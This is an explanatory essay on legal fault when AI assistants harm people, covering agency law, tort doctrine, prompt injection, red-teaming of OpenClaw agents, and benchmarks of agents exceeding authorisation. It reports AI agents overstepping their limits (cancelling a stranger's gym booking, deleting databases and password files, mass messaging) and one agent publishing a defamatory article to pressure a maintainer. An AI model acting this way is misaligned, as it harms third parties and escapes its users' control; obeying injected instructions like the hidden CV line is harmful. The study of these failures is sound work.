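# Who is at fault when an AI assistant acts on a user's angry message, or is persuaded by another AI, and causes harm

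## What does it mean to be at fault when an AI assistant did the act?

A personal AI assistant is a computer program that acts on behalf of a person, its user. Besides answering questions, it can send messages, spend money, post online and change accounts. It works from written language, and people write to it less carefully than they would write a contract. It may therefore mistake an angry remark for an instruction, or follow another AI's suggestion, and harm somebody its user never clearly told it to harm. Because no human performed the act, courts and anyone else assigning blame must decide which people or companies should be held responsible.

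Legislators and judges made nearly all of the relevant law with people, companies and ordinary goods in mind. Most of the law discussed here is from the United States, with some from the United Kingdom (chiefly England and Wales), the European Union and Canada where their law differs or their courts have ruled. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that American tort law (on civil wrongs) and agency law (on people who act for others) vary from state to state. Their analysis starts from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made rules, which courts are free to follow or not.

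### Dana and her landlord: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, Dana's landlord keeps her deposit. She writes to her AI assistant, "Someone should make this man pay." The assistant posts false accusations of theft against him and uses an old shared login to cancel his bookings, and he loses $20,000.

In the second version, Dana says nothing. A rival landlord runs an AI that persuades Dana's assistant to post the same accusations and cancel the same bookings. The rival's AI is the persuading AI, Dana's is the persuaded assistant, and the rival landlord is the operator, meaning the person or company that set the persuading AI running.

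### How an assistant turns a message into actions

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce text. Other software connects the model to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and runs them when the model outputs a request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit that developers use to build agents on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives the user's message along with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far. It then produces text, a tool request or both. The software runs any requested tool and returns the result to the model, which produces its next response. The cycle stops when a response contains no tool request.

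In Anthropic's example, a developer makes a one-line request to fix the failing tests in a piece of software. The model runs the tests and finds three failures, opens the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. The developer specified none of these steps. By default, the kit does not limit the number of rounds or the money spent.

The assistant would process Dana's sentence in the same way. It might search for the landlord's name, then find his booking site and a saved password that still works. The model uses the text of each result to choose its next step, so it could decide to cancel the bookings several steps after anything Dana wrote, based on material she had forgotten about.

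Someone also decided what the assistant could do without asking permission. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can approve certain tools in advance, block others, or have the software ask permission each time. The model receives a refusal as the result of its request, then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Requiring permission before the first accusation went online might have stopped the whole episode, or might only have led the assistant to try another approach.

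Dana's message is also only a small part of the model's input. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices, and its *Agent loop* describes much the same cycle of prompt, tool and result. Its *Agent runtime* lists the files that the software inserts into the model's instructions at the start of a session. They include operating instructions, a persona, a profile of the user, notes on how the user wants tools handled, and a long-term memory.

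In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw assistants to email and chat, gave them unrestricted command-line access to virtual computers, and had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. They point out that an OpenClaw assistant on a personal machine can by default reach every file, credential and service there, including any old login. The assistant can also rewrite its own memory and instruction files, so one conversation can change how it behaves in the next. It can act without a message too, because a timer starts it every thirty minutes to go through a checklist, although this feature often failed in the trial. So in the second version, Dana's assistant may be active even while she is silent.

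A language model receives everything as text, whoever wrote it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model has no built-in division between instructions to follow and data to process. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, the model may obey the candidate. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data separate. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because the available defences only add this separation on top of a technology that lacks it.

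Those defences still help. Developers label which passages come from the user and which from a web page, and they train models to give the user's more weight. But a label records only where a passage came from. Dana's outburst carries the same label as a plain order to cancel the bookings would, because both are messages from the user, so the model has to tell them apart by interpreting their wording and context. A message from the rival's AI would arrive differently, perhaps as an email that the assistant opens with a tool. Yet in Anthropic's kit, even a tool's result reaches the model in the same type of message as the user's input, with a marking on the content to distinguish the two.

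How well such markings work depends on the model. The assistants that Shapira and colleagues tested tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the model could not check whether a message came from that person. The researchers were looking for failures, and their results show that such failures happen, but not how often.

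### Who could have to answer

The table lists the parties who could be at fault. "Maker" covers the middle three: the model developer, the author of the agent software and the firm that sells it.

| Who | Part played | In Dana's story |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the assistant its tasks, accounts and permissions | Dana |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The company whose model picked the accusations and the cancellations |
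| Author of the agent software | Writes the loop, the tools and the approval settings | Whoever let the assistant post and log in without asking |
| Selling firm | Packages the finished service and offers it to the public | The firm that Dana pays each month |
| Operator of another AI | Sets running an AI that influences the assistant | The rival landlord, in the second version |
| Attacker | Plants text meant to hijack the assistant | The rival landlord again, if he meant his AI to do this |

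One company may fill all three maker roles, or there may be no seller. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, the agent software was OpenClaw's, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and the freely downloadable Kimi K2.5, and the researchers chose the permissions themselves. A user who installs such software at home likewise makes choices that a paying customer leaves to the seller.

The real chain can be longer. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, lists seven stages, from collecting training data to monitoring the system in use. A different firm may handle each stage, possibly in a different country, and it is currently unclear what each firm owes to a stranger harmed by the system. Judges have dealt with long supply chains before. The Commission cites *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about a snail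 in a bottle of ginger beer, in which responsibility fell on the producer rather than the shop.

Unlike ginger beer, an AI assistant can delegate. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes how an assistant may split one task among thousands of subordinate agents, until nobody can easily reconstruct who or what decided each step. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives, by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them. They compare a harmless chatbot with a known owner to a Pomeranian, and a dangerous system that nobody controls to a wolf. Dana's assistant has a known owner, but the rival's AI has one only if someone can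 trace it to him. If nobody can, the injured landlord can pursue only Dana and the makers.

He cannot seek redress from the assistant itself. The Law Commission explains that an AI system has no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company hold rights and owe duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. This status does not require consciousness, since companies have it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes the same position in American law, which Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have written into statute. Some scholars, however, would let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts so that courts could hold them to account.

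### Blame, liability and guilt

Someone who calls Dana "at fault" may mean that she deserves blame, that she owes the landlord money, or that she has committed a crime. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a person may owe compensation for an accident that hardly anyone would blame them for, or may behave badly without breaking any law.

Moral blame concerns what a person deserves, given what they knew, wanted and could control. Shapira and colleagues distinguish psychologists' study of how people assign blame from philosophers' debate about how people should assign it. Some philosophers suspect that machines create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no person can fairly be blamed.

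Civil liability is an obligation to put right a harm, usually by paying for it. The landlord would bring the claim himself and would have to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. Criminal guilt exposes a person to punishment by the state, and prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a particular state of mind, or mens rea, which may be purpose, knowledge, recklessness or, for some offences, negligence.

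Only a human's state of mind counts. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI handles all its letters to investors and learns that false statements bring in more money. Nobody at the company reads the letters before they go out. English law makes it a crime to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The prosecution would have to show that the company knew the statements were false, or was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, and a company generally counts as knowing something only if some person in it knows it. If the prosecution can show neither, there is no crime, however many investors the letters deceived. Dana's criminal liability likewise depends on what she intended or foresaw, and the assistant's log alone is not enough to establish that.

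Civil liability does not always need a guilty mind. A person who harms another on purpose can be liable for that, but there are other grounds:

- Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Dana might be negligent if a careful person would have removed the old login.
- Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them, without fault of one's own. An employer who pays for a delivery driver's careless crash is the usual case.
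- Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness or intent. Manufacturers of defective products often face it.

People disagree about which liability rule fits an AI assistant, partly because software resembles both goods and services. Gabison and Xian explain that American courts usually apply strict liability to harm from a product and negligence, which asks whether the provider took reasonable care, to harm from a service. They argue that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, and that a negligence rule may then suit them better, possibly with vicarious liability for the principal (the person on whose behalf an agent acts).

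*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, covers harm that nobody intended. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce reasons that no one can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable too, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer could still be liable for an employee who carelessly misuses an AI. The statement does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to take it seriously.

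Whichever ground he chooses, the landlord must connect his loss to what the defendant did. The Law Commission explains that in negligence he must show that the loss was reasonably foreseeable and would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. A later act by someone else, called an intervening act, can break the chain of causation between the conduct and the loss. A defendant might argue that an assistant's surprising choice also broke the chain, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

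The Commission gives the example of an imaginary household robot that injures an infant after passing an enormous number of safety tests. Even if its makers never expected this, it is foreseeable enough that a machine moving around a home might hurt a child. English law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how the harm comes about, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they were not careless, and a claim in negligence fails.

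The injured family would then be unable to recover its loss from anyone in negligence. The Commission calls this a liability gap and adds that such gaps also occur without AI, since many ordinary accidents leave no one liable. Dana's landlord could be in the same position and have to bear the $20,000 himself. For the Commission, whether the law should change depends on whether leaving the loss with the person who suffered it defeats the purposes for which courts impose liability.

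## Has this happened, and how often do assistants exceed what they were told?

Dana's story is invented, but AI assistants have already harmed people without their users telling them to. The best-known incidents happened in 2026 and involved OpenClaw. According to the published accounts, none of them began with an angry message. One began with a casual question about a gym class, and another began after a user gave his assistant a combative personality and then mostly left it alone.

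### The gym waitlist

Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, had OpenClaw book gym classes for him, and it deleted a stranger from a waitlist. Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, broke the story on 10 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

Security technologist Bruce Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the ABC's account, in which the assistant reported within minutes that it had found a way to book Andrew into classes several weeks ahead, far beyond what the gym's system was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The assistant replied that it had tried this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. The booking software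 did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling, so the cancellation went through and Andrew moved up to third. He asked the assistant to undo it, but it said it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

A stranger lost a place in a queue for an exercise class, a very small harm. But the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice the next day. ASD (2026) wrote that the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and treated the incident as an example of risks it had already warned about. Engadget got no reply from Anthropic, which it names as the company behind the agent, or from the developer of the booking software. Andrew said he didn't beat himself up about it but took it as a warning to use the assistant responsibly.

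The reports differ slightly on what Andrew wrote. In the account that Schneier quotes, he asked whether a move was possible. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked the assistant to move him up, and ASD likewise refers to a task that the user requested. If he gave an order, the assistant chose a method he had not thought of, but if he only asked a question, it answered by experimenting on somebody else's booking. The second reading is closer to Dana's case, because she did not ask the assistant to do anything either. It is also better supported, since Schneier was quoting the original report and the others were summarising it.

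Andrew was not angry, though, and he did want to move up the list. He has a strong incentive to describe his message as innocent. The public account relies heavily on him and on his assistant's messages to him, and an assistant's statement that a cancellation "went through" is weaker evidence than the gym's records would be.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on his blog at the time that the assistant responded by posting a link to an article it had written, in which it accused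 Shambaugh of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the assistant's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the affair and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he never wrote. It withdrew the piece and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

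At first, nobody knew who was running the assistant. Shambaugh thought a person might have ordered the attack, or the assistant might have produced it unprompted, influenced by the file that defines its personality. The person behind it came forward anonymously in mid-February. The press calls him the operator, but he was in Dana's position, as the user who had set up the assistant and assigned its tasks.

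The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives the operator's account. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source software. He had told the assistant to find projects, write code and submit it on a schedule it set itself. He rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the assistant did. His own messages were short, such as "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." He claims that he neither asked for the article nor read it before it appeared. He says that when the assistant told him about the negative reaction, he replied that it should act more professionally.

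He also published the personality file, which described the assistant as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not let humans or other AIs bully it. The file prohibited leaking private information and being "an asshole", but explicitly allowed everything else. Shambaugh could easily see how an assistant with these instructions would write a tirade against someone who rejected its code. But the file also invited the assistant to rewrite it over time, so we can't tell from the published text which lines the user wrote himself.

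"Respond how you want" is the closest thing to an offhand remark in any of these cases, but The Decoder lists it among the user's typical messages and does not connect it with the article about Shambaugh. The hostility seems to have come from standing instructions that applied to everyone the assistant dealt with, whereas Dana's sentence was about one man.

The user apologised to Shambaugh if the experiment had "personally harmed" him. He has not explained why he left the assistant running for six days after the article went up. He had protected his own personal data by running the assistant on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, according to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki. Shambaugh believes that the article was unplanned, but the only evidence of what the user did and did not write is the user's own word, and he remains anonymous. Shambaugh asked him to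 shut the assistant down, and its account on the code-hosting site GitHub is no longer active.

### Cases with thinner records

An incident involving an insurance company might be closer to Dana's, but very little about it is on record. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li reports in one sentence that an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurer, and the insurer reopened an investigation. Li took this from a company's blog and includes nothing the user wrote. The assistant may have misread a message, or it may have pursued a complaint that the user was happy for it to pursue. It is not clear that anyone was worse off, and the user may even have gained if the insurer had been about to refuse a claim.

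Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw send him a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to his text messages. By his account in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other people in his contacts. He had not asked it to do this, and his account includes no ambiguous remark that it could have mistaken for a request.

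Other incidents hurt mainly the user. Li mentions an OpenClaw assistant that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. He adds that in her case and the insurer's, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the assistant had done and why, because such systems leave few records and may behave differently when given the same task twice. Dana's landlord would face the same difficulty in making a claim.

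None of these incidents is known to have led to a court ruling on who was at fault. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* describes the gym case as being in "something of a legal vacuum", since the assistant cannot be liable. Li cites a less similar case, in which a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to go ahead in July 2024 against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court held that both Workday and an employer using the software could be directly liable. The ruling was only about whether the claim could proceed, and the software was doing the job that employers had bought it to do.

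### How often assistants overstep in tests

A handful of news stories cannot show how common this behaviour is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure it with a set of test tasks called AuthorizationBench. They began with 44 publicly documented cases in which an AI agent exceeded its user's instructions, although neither the user nor the agent's design was malicious. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which acts the user had not authorised.

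In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The instruction covers reading the forum but not posting there from the user's account. In one run, the assistant published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. Zhang and colleagues scored that run as both a completed task and an unauthorised act.

Every task puts some pressure on the assistant to overstep, and Zhang and colleagues list fourteen kinds. Five come from the user's instructions or settings, such as a request that names a result but leaves its extent unclear, or an old instruction that no longer applies. The other nine come from the surroundings, such as an approved procedure that is slower than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority who makes an act sound reasonable or urgent. Two of the nine are malicious: planted text containing a direct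 command to act, and a forged policy or approval that makes the act look permitted.

Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure. They ran these in a simulated environment of email accounts, files and online services. The assistant could always finish the task properly, but nothing blocked it from doing the unauthorised act. A simulated user could answer the assistant's questions. It refused permission for the unauthorised act if asked, but never warned against it unprompted.

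The study tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three different pieces of agent software. Each of these 24 configurations ran every task once, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results. A human labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on whether the assistant had overstepped in 97 of them.

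The assistants committed at least one of the listed unauthorised acts in 1,315 runs (19.2%). Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's agent software. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure on the assistant was malicious. Assistants overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%), a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. An assistant can therefore go too far even when nobody is attacking the user. The comparison is weaker evidence about a determined persuader like the rival landlord's AI, because the malicious tasks used planted text and forged documents. Persuasion through conversation alone counts as ordinary pressure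 in this classification.

Completing a task also doesn't show whether an assistant kept to its instructions. Across the 24 configurations, the rate of task completion did not correlate with the rate of overstepping. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% also contained an unauthorised act, which a user who checked only that the job was done would miss.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether assistants are more careful when somebody could get hurt. They used 91 further pairs, in which the unauthorised act either did or did not cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach, a financial loss or the spread of defamatory content. The rate of unauthorised acts was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant over all the models. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more restrained when harm was at stake.

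Assistants overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before drawing that conclusion. In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs in which the assistant contacted the user, it did so only after its first unauthorised act. Andrew, too, learned of the cancellation after it was done. *DelegationBench* (2026), a related set of tests, found that models ask less often while acting than their own judgments about when to ask would suggest.

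### Wording and software make a difference

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that write and manage software. In one scenario, a user casually asks an assistant to tidy a messy folder. The folder holds two junk files, some project files, and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords to a live system. A careful assistant would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products shown destroyed the password file. Qu and colleagues also cite a real case from 2026, in which a coding agent erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backup.

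The test set has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. It uses fixed rules, rather than a model's judgment, to flag particular acts, such as deleting the password file. A person rechecked a sample of 50 runs and found that the rules had caught every real case, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower than reported, though all the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

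Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of spelling out the user's limits by running 76 scenarios with and without a paragraph stating what the user consented to. In Anthropic's Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1%. The rate rose by 17.2 percentage points with the MiniMax-M2.7 model and by 11.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect was much weaker in the larger test set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways. For GLM-4.6, it was only 2.6 points. Clear limits probably help, but how much depends a good deal on the situation.

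The choice of agent software mattered more. The table gives the share of runs in the larger test set in which the assistant overstepped.

| Agent software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. If they are right, the developer of the agent software has a great deal of control over the risk, and so may bear more responsibility when the assistant causes harm.

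Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands, but it did only slightly better, at 18.1%, than Anthropic's software at 19.6% and OpenAI's at 19.7%. The two teams used different models, tasks and tools, so it is hard to tell which difference removed OpenHands' advantage. A product's good result in one set of tests may not carry over to another kind of work.

### Why these are not rates for daily use

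Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the assistant to exceed its authority in one of them, but that holds only for tasks like theirs. They started from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, and built a temptation into every task. Most everyday requests, such as setting a reminder, contain no such temptation.

Nobody has published what proportion of daily tasks resemble those in AuthorizationBench, but suppose it were one in fifty, and that assistants never overstepped in the others. The overall rate would then be 19.2% divided by fifty, or about one task in 260. An assistant that handled fifty tasks a day would still overstep about once every five days.

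The measured rate also depends on how researchers choose their scenarios. *SNARE* (2026), a later study of coding agents, used scenarios designed to elicit overstepping and reports it in 19.5% of harmless tasks, compared with an average of 10.8% in Qu and colleagues' study.

The tests could overstate the problem in real life. The simulated environment had no barriers, while a real assistant may need approval before it can post or pay. Many of the unauthorised acts were also trivial. More than a third of those that Zhang and colleagues counted came from tasks with no direct harm, and an example they give of overstepping is reacting to one's own code submission without being asked.

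Assistants could overstep more often in real use for other reasons too. Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorised acts they had listed in advance. They limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, and did not test OpenClaw or any other assistant that runs for weeks and builds up a memory. Repeating a task also adds to the risk. When they ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, the assistant overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. Their simulated user was also calm, consistent and always available, unlike many real users.

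Dana's message differs from all of these tests in a more basic way, because she gave her assistant no task. In both sets of tests, the user gives the assistant a real task, which it then carries too far. None of the fourteen pressures is anger, either. An assistant that harmed her landlord would first have had to decide that she had asked for something, and these error rates do not measure how often that happens.

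## When does an angry remark count as permission to act?

Anyone judging whether Dana's assistant went beyond its instructions must first decide whether she gave it any. "Someone should make this man pay" has the form of a statement, but people can use the same words to vent anger or to get something done.

Following John Searle, philosophers of language distinguish expressives, which are utterances that vent a feeling, from directives, which are meant to get the hearer to do something. "It's freezing in here" may be a grumble or a request to whoever is sitting by the open window. The hearer has to work out which from the situation and what they know of the speaker.

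In the traditional account, four knights heard Henry II of England rage about Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, in December 1170. They mistook his anger for permission to act and killed Becket in his cathedral. The king later swore that he had neither ordered nor wanted the killing, but he accepted that his anger might have prompted it.

Dana didn't say what should be done, by when, or by whom. But she typed her remark to a program meant to do things for her, when she could have complained to a friend. This is only weak evidence that she wanted something done, because people also chat with their assistants. Even if she did, "pay" could have had its ordinary meaning, since the man is holding her deposit. An assistant that took her words as a request could have drafted a letter demanding the money, which would have harmed nobody.

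### What an agent may reasonably believe

Agency law has long dealt with vague instructions, because people who delegate rarely spell everything out. Its rules differ little between American states. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, Duke University law professor Deborah DeMott attributes this consistency partly to the three Restatements of Agency, published in 1933, 1958 and 2006. She was the reporter, or lead drafter, for the third.

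Under Section 2.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes the agent to act that way. The belief must also accord with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent. A court therefore needs to know what the principal communicated, what the agent believed, and whether the belief was reasonable.

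A user's private wishes don't give an assistant permission to act. If Dana secretly hoped for revenge but wrote only about her deposit, the assistant had no authority to take revenge. But if a reasonable agent would have taken her words as an order, she gave permission, even if she was only venting.

Conduct can also communicate something, though often not much. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a Massachusetts case in which a man ordered railcars for scrap and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued a company that had given him an email address on its domain. The court found that the address showed he had some connection with the company, but didn't show he had authority to buy railcars for it. Otherwise, a night watchman with a company address could commit his employer to a contract.

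The railcar case was about apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe about the agent. This doctrine usually helps people who dealt with the agent because they trusted an impression the principal had created, and Dana's landlord did not deal with her assistant on that basis. But the court's reasoning also fits actual authority. Leaving an old login where her assistant could find it conveyed very little about what Dana wanted done with it.

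The agent's belief is harder to establish. A human assistant can testify about what they thought their employer meant. An AI assistant may have written out some reasoning before it acted, but *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites experiments in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced their answers. A line in the log such as "the user wants him punished" is therefore poor evidence of a belief, if the program has beliefs at all. A court would probably have to rely on the objective half of the test and ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the same messages.

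Section 2.02 gives an agent authority for acts that the principal's words designate or imply, and for incidental acts needed to achieve what the principal wants. Open Casebook, a free online law textbook, uses the example of someone told to repair a set of brakes. The instruction covers choosing a socket wrench, but plainly not opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Whether it covers ordering the necessary parts is less clear.

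In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at three in the afternoon. It must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but the boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although two other services cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think this was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. They also cite a comment in the Restatement that a principal who leaves an agent a lot of discretion may regret it later, but must accept whatever the agent reasonably does with it.

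The example depends on the boss having set a goal. Desai and Riedl mention a more alarming scenario from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which a student asks an AI agent for help coping with a boring class and the agent phones in a bomb threat. Unlike Dana, the student did make a request, so the agent had permission to do something, perhaps to summarise the lecture. No reasonable agent could believe that permission extended to a bomb threat.

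### Why serious harm needs clearer words

DeMott treats an agent's duty of loyalty to the principal as the benchmark for interpreting the principal's instructions. A loyal agent would notice that false accusations of theft expose Dana to a lawsuit, that she has a lawful way to pursue her deposit, and that it could ask her before acting. The worse an act would be for the principal, and the easier it is to check first, the less reasonable it is for an agent to treat a hint as permission.

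Under section 8.09, an agent must comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Cheong and colleagues add that an agent has no duty to follow an order that would expose the agent to criminal or civil liability, and should tell the principal when declining one. So a human assistant could not defend making the unlawful accusations by claiming a duty to obey.

A person can still authorise a wrongful act. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of someone who hires an agent to fight a person and is then liable for the injuries. If Dana had written "post that he's a thief, I don't care whether it's true", she would have authorised the post. An act's illegality makes it harder to infer permission from an ambiguous remark, but it doesn't protect a user who gave permission explicitly.

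Whether an angry remark counts as permission matters more when the agent is an AI. Human agents are always liable for their own torts, whether or not the principal is liable too, so a landlord defamed by Dana's human assistant could sue the assistant. An AI assistant cannot be sued, so if Dana gave no permission, the landlord has to find another ground for suing her or sue someone else.

### Approving the act afterwards

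Dana could also become responsible by ratifying what the assistant did, that is, by accepting it once she learns of it. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes section 4.01, which defines ratification as the affirmance of another's earlier act, so that the act takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Ratification needs only the principal's assent. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that it binds the principal as if she had given authority at the time of the act.

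Dana has to know what she is accepting. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. If her assistant tells her only that it has "dealt with" the landlord, she does not ratify its actions by being pleased.

Keeping a benefit can show approval without words. Suppose the landlord offers Dana $500 to have the accusations taken down. If she knows exactly what the assistant did, leaves the posts up and keeps the money, a court could well conclude that she has adopted the assistant's act, because she would have no claim to the $500 without it. If he only returns her deposit, her keeping it is much weaker evidence of approval, because he already owed it to her.

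In the real incidents, it is harder to tell whether the user approved. In the gym case, Andrew asked his assistant to undo the cancellation, which is the opposite of approval, but he kept the place he had gained. The man behind the article about Scott Shambaugh says he told his assistant to act more professionally, which sounds like disapproval, but he then left it running for days. Whether he decided to approve or was just neglectful depends on what he had read and when.

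A more basic obstacle may be that Dana has nothing to ratify, if an AI assistant cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's page describes a dispute over an unlawful text-message advertisement sent by a company called AC Referral. The plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified the advertisement, but the court held that a company cannot ratify the act of someone who was neither its agent nor purporting to be. Dana could still be liable for her own conduct after she found out, for instance if she chose to leave accusations she knew to be false on an account she controls.

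### Whether agency law fits software at all

Under the orthodox legal view, an AI assistant is not an agent. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that an agent must be a legal person, which a computer program is not. A program is a tool of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The law professor Daniel Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook chapter, also excludes programs from being agents, even when they serve as intermediaries. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, uses the phrase "electronic agent", but its official commentary calls such a program a machine and the tool of the person using it.

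Under this view, a user or company can't blame the software as though it were a separate person. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's claim that it wasn't responsible for a discount its website chatbot had wrongly promised. Desai and Riedl cite the case as a warning against legal personhood for software, which they fear would be used to avoid liability.

But the instrument view is less helpful with Dana's message, because an assistant built on a language model has to decide whether each message is an order, which a fax machine never has to do. If a fax machine sends a letter to the wrong number, people ask what the owner did and whether she was careful, not whether the machine reasonably believed that she wanted this. DeMott was writing in 2006 about programs that made transactions within limits set by their programming.

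Several scholars therefore borrow from agency law without claiming that it applies directly. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses legal and economic ideas about human agents to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, though Kolt concludes that the law's usual ways of controlling human agents have no simple equivalents for AI. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and want it to guide policy "only by analogy". They criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to the principal when the law also protects outsiders who deal with agents. The landlord is an outsider too, but he never chose to deal with Dana's assistant.

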